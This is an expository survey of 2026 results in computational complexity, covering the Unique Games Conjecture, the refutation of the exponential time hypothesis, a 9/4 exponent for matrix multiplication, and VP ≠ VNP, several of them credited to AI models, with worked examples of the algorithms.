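*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that some researchers suspected 1.5 was the limit and tried to prove it, but in 2020 a new algorithm achieved 1.5 minus 10⁻³⁶. The improvement has no practical value, but it showed that 1.5 was not the limit. Nathan Klein, one of the algorithm's inventors, expects the true limit to be 4/3.

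Researchers now know the exact limit for another problem, Max-Cut, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A teacher faces this problem when splitting a class into two teams to separate as many pairs of troublemakers as possible. Assigning each student by coin toss separates half of the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that, on average, separates at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best possible split.

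Their algorithm begins by placing the points of the network on the surface of a sphere, usually one with many dimensions, with linked points as far apart as possible. If two linked points form an angle θ at the centre, their link scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if the points coincide and 1 if they are at opposite poles. Semidefinite programming, a relative of linear programming, finds the arrangement with the highest total. The allowed arrangements include putting one team at each pole, which scores exactly the number of linked pairs separated, so the highest total is at least as large as the best cut.

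The algorithm then slices the sphere in half through its centre, in a random direction, and makes each half a team. The slice separates two points at angle θ with probability θ/π. On average, then, a link keeps this share of its score:

(θ/π) ÷ ((1 − cos θ)/2)

The share is smallest at an angle of about 134 degrees, where it is 0.878. Every link keeps at least that share of its score on average, so the whole cut does too. In a triangle, for example, the three points are 120 degrees apart and each link scores 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Any slice cuts two of the three links, which is the maximum possible.

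### The Unique Games theorem

For decades nobody knew whether a better algorithm could beat 0.878. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) reports that the strongest earlier result showed it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17, or about 0.941, which left open whether an algorithm could guarantee a figure between the two.

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close the gap. It concerns puzzles called unique games. Suppose that every variable is a digit from 0 to 9 and every constraint fixes the difference between two of them, counting round from 9 to 0. Choosing one digit then determines the other, hence the name. If all the constraints are compatible, the puzzle is easy, because you can try all ten values for one variable and follow the consequences. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes hard when the constraints are only almost compatible.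 With enough possible values for each variable, it would be NP-hard to tell apart puzzles in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints and puzzles in which none satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture makes the same claim for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as you like.

Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell then showed that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible guarantee for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves a limited number of variables. Under the conjecture, a suitable version of the Goemans–Williamson method would be optimal for all of them.

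An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture as a step in its work on a different question, and the company released the proof on 6 October 2026 as one of several hundred mathematical papers. The proof gives a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3-SAT formula into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies nearly all of the game's constraints, and otherwise every assignment fails nearly all of them. A fast way to tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) found that the accompanying Lean proof runs to 475 files and covers the full statement and several older theorems that the proof depends on.

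Many specialists had doubted the conjecture, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had always believed it and had worked towards a proof for years. In her first reaction, which her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said she found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "alien craziness".

According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the release also contains a direct hardness proof for Max-Cut that doesn't use unique games. It shows that if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.878 of the best cut, however fast the computer or skilled the programmer. Another paper in the release addresses vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. Repeatedly taking both ends of an untouched link until none is left gives a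 set at most twice as large as necessary. The paper proves that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

These limits describe the worst possible network, and many networks are easier. If the best cut separates 99% of the links, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm is guaranteed to separate nearly 94% on average. For networks in which no point has more than d links, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, improved the guarantee by an amount roughly proportional to 1/d. They also proved, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that no fast method can do much better.

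The theorem also gives no reason to expect the worst case at any practical size. Xie notes that the procedure for turning formulas into unique games has a running time of n raised to a gigantic power, so even a tiny formula could produce a game too large to write down. When Goemans and Williamson tried their algorithm on several kinds of random network, its cuts were usually within about 4% of the total score on the sphere. The best cut can't exceed that score, so anyone who runs the algorithm can see the most that a better cut could gain on their own network, which is often far less than the 12% that the guarantee allows.

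## The exponential time hypothesis: refuted by an algorithm no computer can use

Trying every setting of the n variables in a 3-SAT formula takes about 2ⁿ steps. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a faster 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer, whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that means about 10²¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. Later algorithms lowered the base to about 1.307 but still took exponential time.

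In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, which states that there is some constant c above 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. The hypothesis would hold even if c were only 0.01, in which case it would take 100 extra variables to double the work. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which does not rule out a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, far more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

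The strong exponential time hypothesis, or SETH, is about formulas with longer clauses. In k-SAT, each clause has up to k alternatives, and the known algorithms save less and less over exhaustive search as k increases. According to SETH, the saving shrinks to nothing, so for any given saving, such as 2^(0.99n) steps instead of 2ⁿ, there is some k for which no algorithm achieves it. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

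### Why theorists relied on it

Assuming only P ≠ NP, a theorist can show that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but not whether the best algorithm takes 2^√n steps or 2ⁿ. ETH made it possible to estimate this. For example, a standard translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a flat road map with about s² junctions. The map has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once only if the formula has a solution. An algorithm that solved maps with n junctions in far fewer than 2^√n steps would therefore solve the formula in far fewer than 2ˢ steps. ETH rules this out, so the known algorithms for such maps, which take roughly 2^√n steps, had to be close to the best possible.

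Lance Fortnow lists other consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If ETH holds, trying every group of k people in a network is essentially the best way to find k who are all friends. SETH even had consequences for problems that computers already solve in polynomial time, such as computing edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that under SETH no algorithm could take only n^1.99.

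There was little direct evidence for ETH. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), William Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on why he believed various hardness assumptions. He believed P ≠ NP partly because many people had looked for a fast SAT algorithm without finding one, but more because such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. He had only the first kind of reason to believe ETH, and wished for something like the Cook–Levin theorem to support it.

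### Two refutations

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic posted a separate refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing about 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Both algorithms count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any. They run in time

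2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where the O stands for a constant multiplier that doesn't depend on n. As n grows, √log n eventually outgrows log log n by any factor, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. However small a constant c someone picks, the running time ends up below 2^(cn). OpenAI's algorithm achieves this for k-SAT with any fixed k, so SETH fails too.

Both companies also produced Lean proofs. OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked that the Lean proof's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result.

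Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote shorter expositions of the proof, giving up the best bound for simplicity. Kintali gives a separate algorithm for each c, with a running time of 2^(cn) times a polynomial. This is enough to refute the original ETH, which, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains, claims that a single c gives a lower bound on the running time of every algorithm. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and develop them.

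OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof, and an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, invited colleagues to join in. The three had apparently not given a verdict by 7 November, when the news site ShiftDelete published *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Two Lean proofs and an independent human-readable one show that the hypothesis is false, whatever the three conclude about the details of OpenAI's paper.

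### Counting solutions with a dial

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the algorithm in the main part of OpenAI's paper. Suppose a formula with 100 variables splits into two halves of 50 variables, with no clause containing variables from both. You can count the solutions of each half separately and multiply the two counts, which means trying about 2⁵¹ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their clauses connect variables from every part. The algorithm gets around this by using a family of altered formulas, some of which do split, and working back from them to the original.

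Dias and Lima's example has three variables and two clauses:

(a or b) and (b or c)

The formula has five solutions. In four of them b is true, and in the fifth b is false and a and c are both true. Both clauses contain b, so the formula doesn't split.

1. Turn the counting into arithmetic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give a clause "x or y" the score x + y − xy, which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiply the two clauses' scores for each of the eight settings, then add up the products. The total is the number of solutions.
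2. Add a dial, T. In the second clause only, replace b with the blend (1 − T)b + Tc. When T is 0, this is just b, so the total is still the number of solutions.
3. Turn the dial to 1. The second clause becomes "c or c" and no longer mentions b. The formula now splits into "a or b", which has three solutions, and "c", which has one. The total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Work back to 0. The total changes with the dial along a straight line, and its slope is −2. Moving the dial back by one unit therefore raises the total from 3 to 5, the correct count.

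You can check the line by hand. If c is 1, the second clause always scores 1, and three settings of a and b satisfy the first clause, which adds 3 to the total. If c is 0, the second clause scores (1 − T)b, so each of the two settings with b equal to 1 adds 1 − T. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = ½ it is 4, which isn't a count of solutions, but the algorithm only needs the line.

A large formula produces a curve with many bends instead of a line. The algorithm reconstructs the curve from its height at several dial positions, its slope there, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. These rates of change take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at the exact dial position, not slightly to either side.

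Even at the best positions, some links between the groups remain. The algorithm replaces these links with summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, and tries every combination of values the summaries could have. For each combination, it can count within each group separately. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer summaries or dial positions means calculating more rates of change. The hard part of the proof is a construction that keeps the time for all three tasks far below 2ⁿ while each group becomes a smaller and smaller share of the variables.

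The method also requires every variable to appear in at most three clauses. To ensure this, it first uses sparsification to replace the formula with many others that have few clauses each. It then replaces each frequently used variable with several copies and adds clauses that force the copies to agree. Impagliazzo and Paturi developed sparsification with Francis Zane, and theorists had relied on it for years to derive results from ETH.

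### Faster in the limit, useless at every real size

OpenAI's best bound comes from a different algorithm, described in an appendix, that combines tables of numbers along a network. Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that it runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The algorithm in the main text does the same up to an even larger size, about 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

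The first threshold comes from rounding. The appendix algorithm controls how much information its tables keep by taking roughly the number of binary digits in the size of its input, dividing by 131,072 and rounding down. For input sizes below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ the result is zero, so the clever method can't start and the program tries every setting instead.

A program can behave like this and still refute ETH, because the hypothesis is asymptotic, so behavior over a finite range of input sizes doesn't affect it. The hidden constant doesn't affect it either, but matters a lot to anyone who wants to run the program. The table shows the exponent in OpenAI's bound as a multiple of n, for three possible values of the constant. For exhaustive search, the multiple is 1.

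| Variables | Constant 1 | Constant 3 | Constant 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.71 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.38 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

On this scale, the best earlier algorithms for 3-SAT are at about 0.39. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new bound would not match them until there were about 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

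The real constant is much larger. Dias and Lima traced it through the proof for random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable and found that it is about 600,000. A slightly better bound, without the log log n, applies to these formulas, but the proof still doesn't guarantee any gain over exhaustive search until the number of variables exceeds 2 to the power of 530 billion. The program stops being an exhaustive search at far fewer variables, but its guaranteed running time there is still worse than that of exhaustive search.

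Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem, for a reason that is easier to see. It stores the formula in a set of tables, and every two tables share a string of bits that must match. Each extra level of recursion squares the number of tables and divides the exponent per shared bit by about √2 (Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*). Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the number of tables to the fourth power. Starting from ten tables, the first three halvings bring the number to 10,000, then 10¹⁶, then 10⁶⁴. The exponent has to fall by a factor of about 10,000, which takes more than 13 halvings, before the algorithm beats the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT.

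Majdoddin improved the algorithm a great deal. When there are as many clauses as variables, he lowered the size at which it overtakes the best earlier methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate of that size fell from 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. He also showed that better constants won't make the algorithm practical. By his calculation, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but he could not see how to make it practical either. Someone may still find a usable algorithm with an exponent that shrinks, but it would probably need a new idea.

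### Problems that the refutation leaves alone

Fortnow points out that the new algorithm solves k-SAT but does not speed up the solution of many other problems in NP. Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a given target, still takes about 2^(n/2) steps, and the travelling salesman problem with n cities still takes about 2ⁿ. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a computer can turn either problem into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

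For example, a formula for a tour of 1,000 cities might record each city's place in the tour, which takes ten bits per city, or 10,000 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithm would take about 2⁷³⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the existing method. The new algorithm falls further behind as the number of cities grows. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected piece of a network.

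P versus NP is also still open. For large n, the new exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n but larger than n^0.99. A polynomial running time would need an exponent that grows only like log n. Fortnow notes that even a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT with an exponent below every fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, and OpenAI's result is far from that.

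Results that theorists derived from ETH may still be true without it, but some have turned out to be false. Vertex cover, for example, needs only one variable per point of the network, so it now has a subexponential algorithm, which ETH had ruled out. Another example is Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a network into separate groups by adding or removing at most k links, with every point linked to every other in its group and to none outside it. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that this problem had an algorithm subexponential in k, and others soon refuted the conjecture by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves the conjecture. The proof took extra work because the translation to 3-SAT had to keep the formula's size proportional to k.

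Many of the other results need only a small adjustment. WIRED ran a headline about decades of computer science research becoming "irrelevant". Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) reply in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most lower bounds survive under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. The new algorithms don't violate this hypothesis, which allows the exponent to be slightly smaller than n, but not as small as n^0.99 or n raised to any other fixed power below 1.

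Under the older hypothesis, theorists can still rule out an algorithm that finds round trips on flat road maps in 2^(n^0.49) steps, but not one that takes slightly fewer than 2^√n. They can no longer distinguish running times whose exponents differ only by a factor like log n. This matters for some problems where ETH had given a lower bound with an exponent of n log n, because the older hypothesis gives only an exponent slightly below n. For most purposes, the difference doesn't help a planner who needs the best route.

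### How much an unproved assumption is worth

Gasarch wrote that three of his favourite hardness assumptions had been refuted within a month. Besides the exponential time hypothesis, these were the 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses, which Anthropic's models had helped to refute a few weeks earlier. He took some comfort from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which he had also believed, because it meant he had been right about one of the four.

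The long search for a faster 3-SAT algorithm was weaker evidence for ETH than it seemed. Thousands of people had tested solvers on real formulas, but the new algorithms would have run no faster than exhaustive search on any formula they could test. Only a proof could have revealed that such an algorithm existed, and few people had much reason to spend years on a long proof about an unusable program when nearly everyone expected the hypothesis to be true. The same deterrent doesn't apply to a model that can explore such constructions with little effort.

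The assumptions that failed were also unusually precise. Under ETH, the exponent is at least a fixed fraction of n, and reducing it by a factor that grows more slowly than √log n was enough to refute the hypothesis. Refuting P ≠ NP would require a far larger improvement, so the refutation of ETH is only weak evidence against P ≠ NP. It is a much stronger reason to distrust other hypotheses that a slightly better algorithm would refute.

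Gasarch suggested replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that 3-SAT needs 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c between 0 and 1, which could be as low as 0.01. Brunner and colleagues list weaker assumptions to fall back on if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails as well. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for lower bounds that don't rest on any hypothesis, and studies them for circuits with a fixed number of layers. Nobody has yet proved a comparable lower bound for 3-SAT on ordinary computers, which don't have this restriction.

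## Matrix multiplication: a faster method and then a proved limit

In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that no method can multiply matrices almost as fast as writing down the answer. Many researchers had guessed that such a method was possible. The exponential time hypothesis was also wrong, but it was a guess that a limit did exist.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two n-by-n matrices, you multiply each number in a row of the first by the corresponding number in a column of the second, then add the results. This takes n multiplications, and the product has n² entries, so the school method needs n³ multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes matrix multiplication as one of the most frequent operations in computing.

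Theorists write ω (omega) for the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that the number of operations can approach. The school method takes about n³ operations, so ω is at most 3. It can't be below 2, because any method has to produce n² entries.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications, where the school method uses eight. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). In the version given by Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, the seven products are:

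1. p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
2. p₂ = (c + d)e
3. p₃ = a(f − h)
4. p₄ = d(g − e)
5. p₅ = (a + b)h
6. p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
7. p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the answer:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ | p₃ + p₅ |
| Bottom | p₂ + p₄ | p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ |

For example, let a to h be the numbers 1 to 8. The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches the school method's 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

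Saving one multiplication matters because the letters can also stand for whole matrices. Two 4-by-4 matrices can be multiplied by cutting each into four 2-by-2 blocks and applying the formulas to the blocks. This takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of 64. Each further doubling of n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8. When n is 2ᵏ, the method takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which is about n^2.807 because 7 is about 2^2.807. The extra additions don't change the exponent, because adding two matrices takes only n² steps.

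For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Strassen's method takes about 282 million multiplications and the school method takes 1.07 billion.

### From 2.376 to 9/4

Later researchers found larger and more complicated identities. The records in the table come from Fortnow and Gasarch, except for one from September 2026, which Maier reports.

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Work multiplies by this when n doubles |
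|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 |
| 1969 (Strassen) | 2.807 | 7 |
| 1990 (Coppersmith and Winograd) | 2.376 | 5.19 |
| 2024 (Alman and colleagues) | 2.371339 | 5.17 |
| August 2026 (Google DeepMind) | 2.371177 | 5.17 |
| September 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.258 | 4.78 |
| October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 | 4.76 |

In the 36 years up to August 2026, the exponent fell by less than 0.005. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that the improvements since 1987 had been small and "extremely difficult to obtain". The August record refined the laser method, as the earlier improvements had. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how DeepMind's coding agent helped to design a better optimiser for a calculation from the work behind the 2024 record.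 In the two months after the August record, the exponent fell by 0.12.

The laser method could not have gone that far. According to the problem page *Matrix Multiplication*, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall showed in 2015 that even broad generalisations of it can't get below about 2.3078. OpenAI's model started instead from the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with 100 coefficients each can be done with only 199 multiplications, apart from those by fixed numbers, instead of the 10,000 needed to multiply every coefficient of one by every coefficient of the other. The product has 199 coefficients, and its values at 199 points determine all of them. The method evaluates both polynomials at those points, multiplies each pair of values and reconstructs the product from the results.

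*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how the proof carries this saving over to matrices. Multiplying a polynomial f by one long polynomial can replace multiplying f by several short ones. Two short ones fit easily, one in the lowest coefficients of the long polynomial and one in the highest. The proof fits a third, slightly different multiplication between them. Repeating such steps eventually leaves polynomials with a single coefficient. Multiplying f by one of those means multiplying a list of numbers by a single number, which is also the simplest kind of matrix product. The proof then combines many of these small products into a large square one.

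OpenAI proved that a fast method exists without writing one down. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) constructed explicit formulas that work by recursion, like Strassen's, with an exponent as close to 9/4 as you like. Shpilka (2026) also gives an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and Amanov and colleagues proved it for every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients gives an exponent below 9/4, which left open whether a different method could.

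### A lower bound to match

Most people expected the exponent, ω, to keep falling. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes "exponent two" as the goal researchers were approaching. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2, but he was sceptical, only because he saw no strong argument either way.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. It shows that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, even if additions are not counted. The best earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², were constant multiples of n², so they did not show that ω was above 2.

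Maier explains that the proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, people could use it to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows.

The proof derives the figure 9/4 from distances between points. A matrix product involves three matrices, the two inputs and the output, and each pair shares one index. For example, the rows of the first input match the rows of the output. The proof places each matrix at a point and gives each shared index a value equal to the distance between its two matrices. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) gives the values for the decisive arrangement, in which the points are the tips of a tripod with three arms of length 1. Each pair of tips is 2 apart, so the three shared indices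 have a total value of 6. An index shared by all three matrices has a value of 8/3, which the proof uses as its unit. Dividing 6 by 8/3 gives 9/4.

The lower bound does not rule out a much better method at practical sizes. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it requires about 3 million multiplications, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. For 2-by-2 matrices, it requires only three, although Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that Strassen's seven are the fewest possible. But a new method's advantage over the 9/4 methods could not keep growing as a fixed power of n, even one as small as n^0.01.

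It also applies only to arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. It must be correct as algebra for any inputs, and it can't look at the digits of a number. A Boolean circuit works on individual bits with AND, OR and NOT, as computer chips do, and can use tricks such as looking up short patterns of bits in a table. For matrices of zeros and ones, the known methods based on such tricks are faster than the school method by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n, according to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, but nobody has proved that every such method has this limit.

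In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch expects the same limit to hold for Boolean circuits. He had thought 2.25 was a pretty enough number to be the right answer, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Pretty numbers are not a reliable guide, though. The n log n running time for multiplying two n-digit numbers looked equally final until OpenAI's October release improved it. The improvement is even smaller than those in the laser method. The best version that Fortnow and Gasarch report divides the running time by (log n)^κ, where κ = 2^−14.38, so halving the running time would require numbers so long that log n is about 2^21,300.

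### Two more hypotheses, refuted with thin matrices

Faster matrix multiplication also undermined two assumptions about other problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers, then scans the list once for each number, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades, theorists improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, so they adopted the hypotheses that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible.

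Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in October 2026 with algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, for whole numbers of reasonable size. An Anthropic model discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. The model also verified the main results in Lean.

The algorithm multiplies a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. For example, the matrices could describe two groups of N people and a small set of D clubs. The first matrix records which clubs each person in the first group belongs to, and the second does the same for the second group. Each entry of the product counts the clubs that two people have in common. Theorists already knew how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into questions like this about at most about N²/√D pairs.

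Checking those pairs one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole product takes about N². The new method takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product. The method requires N to be at least D¹⁸.

Like Strassen's method, it recursively applies a small identity. This one, due to Arnold Schönhage, computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. The recursion forms a branching tree with a single multiplication at the end of each branch. A program would normally perform all of these multiplications, but this method skips every branch that contributes nothing to the wanted entries. This saves time because the wanted entries share most of the multiplications they need, and each needs only one that no other entry uses.

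Theorists had spent years linking other problems to 3SUM and shortest paths, mostly to show that those problems were hard. Many of the same links now lead to faster algorithms, including ones for comparing two trees of labelled items and for some versions of the knapsack problem. Other links run in the wrong direction to produce a faster algorithm. Nobody knows whether a similar improvement is possible for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, but the 3SUM hypothesis is no longer a reason to think it isn't.

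None of this helps on inputs of realistic size. The new 3SUM method improves on n² by a factor of n^0.0008. Even ignoring constants, the gain would be 1.7% for a billion numbers, and it would be twofold only when n reached 2¹²⁵⁰, a number with 377 digits. A twofold gain on shortest paths needs 2²⁰⁰⁰ points. The constants also matter, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous".

### One hour away

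Vassilevska Williams later wrote that she had been angry with herself when she first saw the model's proof, because she recognised the approach. In 2019 other researchers had proposed related conjectures that she was convinced were false. She thought of a simple way to refute them and tried it on the identities behind the laser method, without success. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried it on a few more identities and wrote up the attempts in March 2023, and nobody had touched the notes since. The notes described the approach the model used, but she and Akmal had not tried it on the right identity, which was in a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith.

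She then gave the notes, the 1982 paper and the paper with the conjectures to two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, without internet access. They refuted the conjectures in about 20 and 27 minutes. In a second prompt, she asked for the step that leads to 3SUM and shortest paths, which both models completed in about 31 and 45 minutes. Without Akmal's notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts, and Fable 5.1 once replied that it did not think such a refutation existed. She concluded that her group had been about an hour of a model's time from the result, and that others may have been almost as close.

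Each model had only one run with the notes, and she chose the 1982 paper knowing that it contained the answer. In 2023 it was one of many papers she and Akmal could have tried. Still, experts in the area already knew and used the paper that contained the missing ingredient. The 3SUM hypothesis had survived partly because people gave up on a good idea too soon.

### The determinant and the permanent

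The lower bound on matrix multiplication came a day after the proof of another limit, on a calculation that takes far more steps. The determinant and the permanent are two numbers that you can calculate from a square matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. To calculate the permanent of a larger matrix, you choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them together. You do this in every possible way and add up the products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign.

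A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A computer can still find its determinant in a few thousand multiplications, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant. Repeated subtraction turns most entries into zeros, and the few that remain are easy to multiply.

This doesn't work for the permanent. A 2-by-2 matrix filled with ones has determinant 0 and permanent 2. If you subtract the first row from the second, the second row becomes zeros. The determinant is still 0, but the permanent has changed from 2 to 0.

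Suppose the rows of a matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Valiant also proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP. The class VP contains the families of polynomials that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute, provided that the number of variables and the degree also stay polynomial. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains the polynomials formed by taking one from VP and summing it over every way of setting some of its variables to 0 or 1, which can give exponentially many terms. The permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP. If circuits of polynomial size could compute it, VP and VNP would be equal.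 Valiant conjectured that they are different.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that he was right, both checked in Lean. The releases came about four hours apart, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called the result the most important of the year so far in his field. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had still given only polynomial lower bounds for the permanent, including one of about n⁴/log n for arithmetic formulas, which can't reuse intermediate results.

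Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs circuits of size at least

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

where the Ω stands for a constant multiplier above zero. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known algorithm, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out. If the constant were 1, Anthropic's bound for a matrix with 1,024 rows would be about 3 million operations, compared with about 2¹⁰²⁴ for the algorithm. It would not overtake n¹⁰ until the matrix had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

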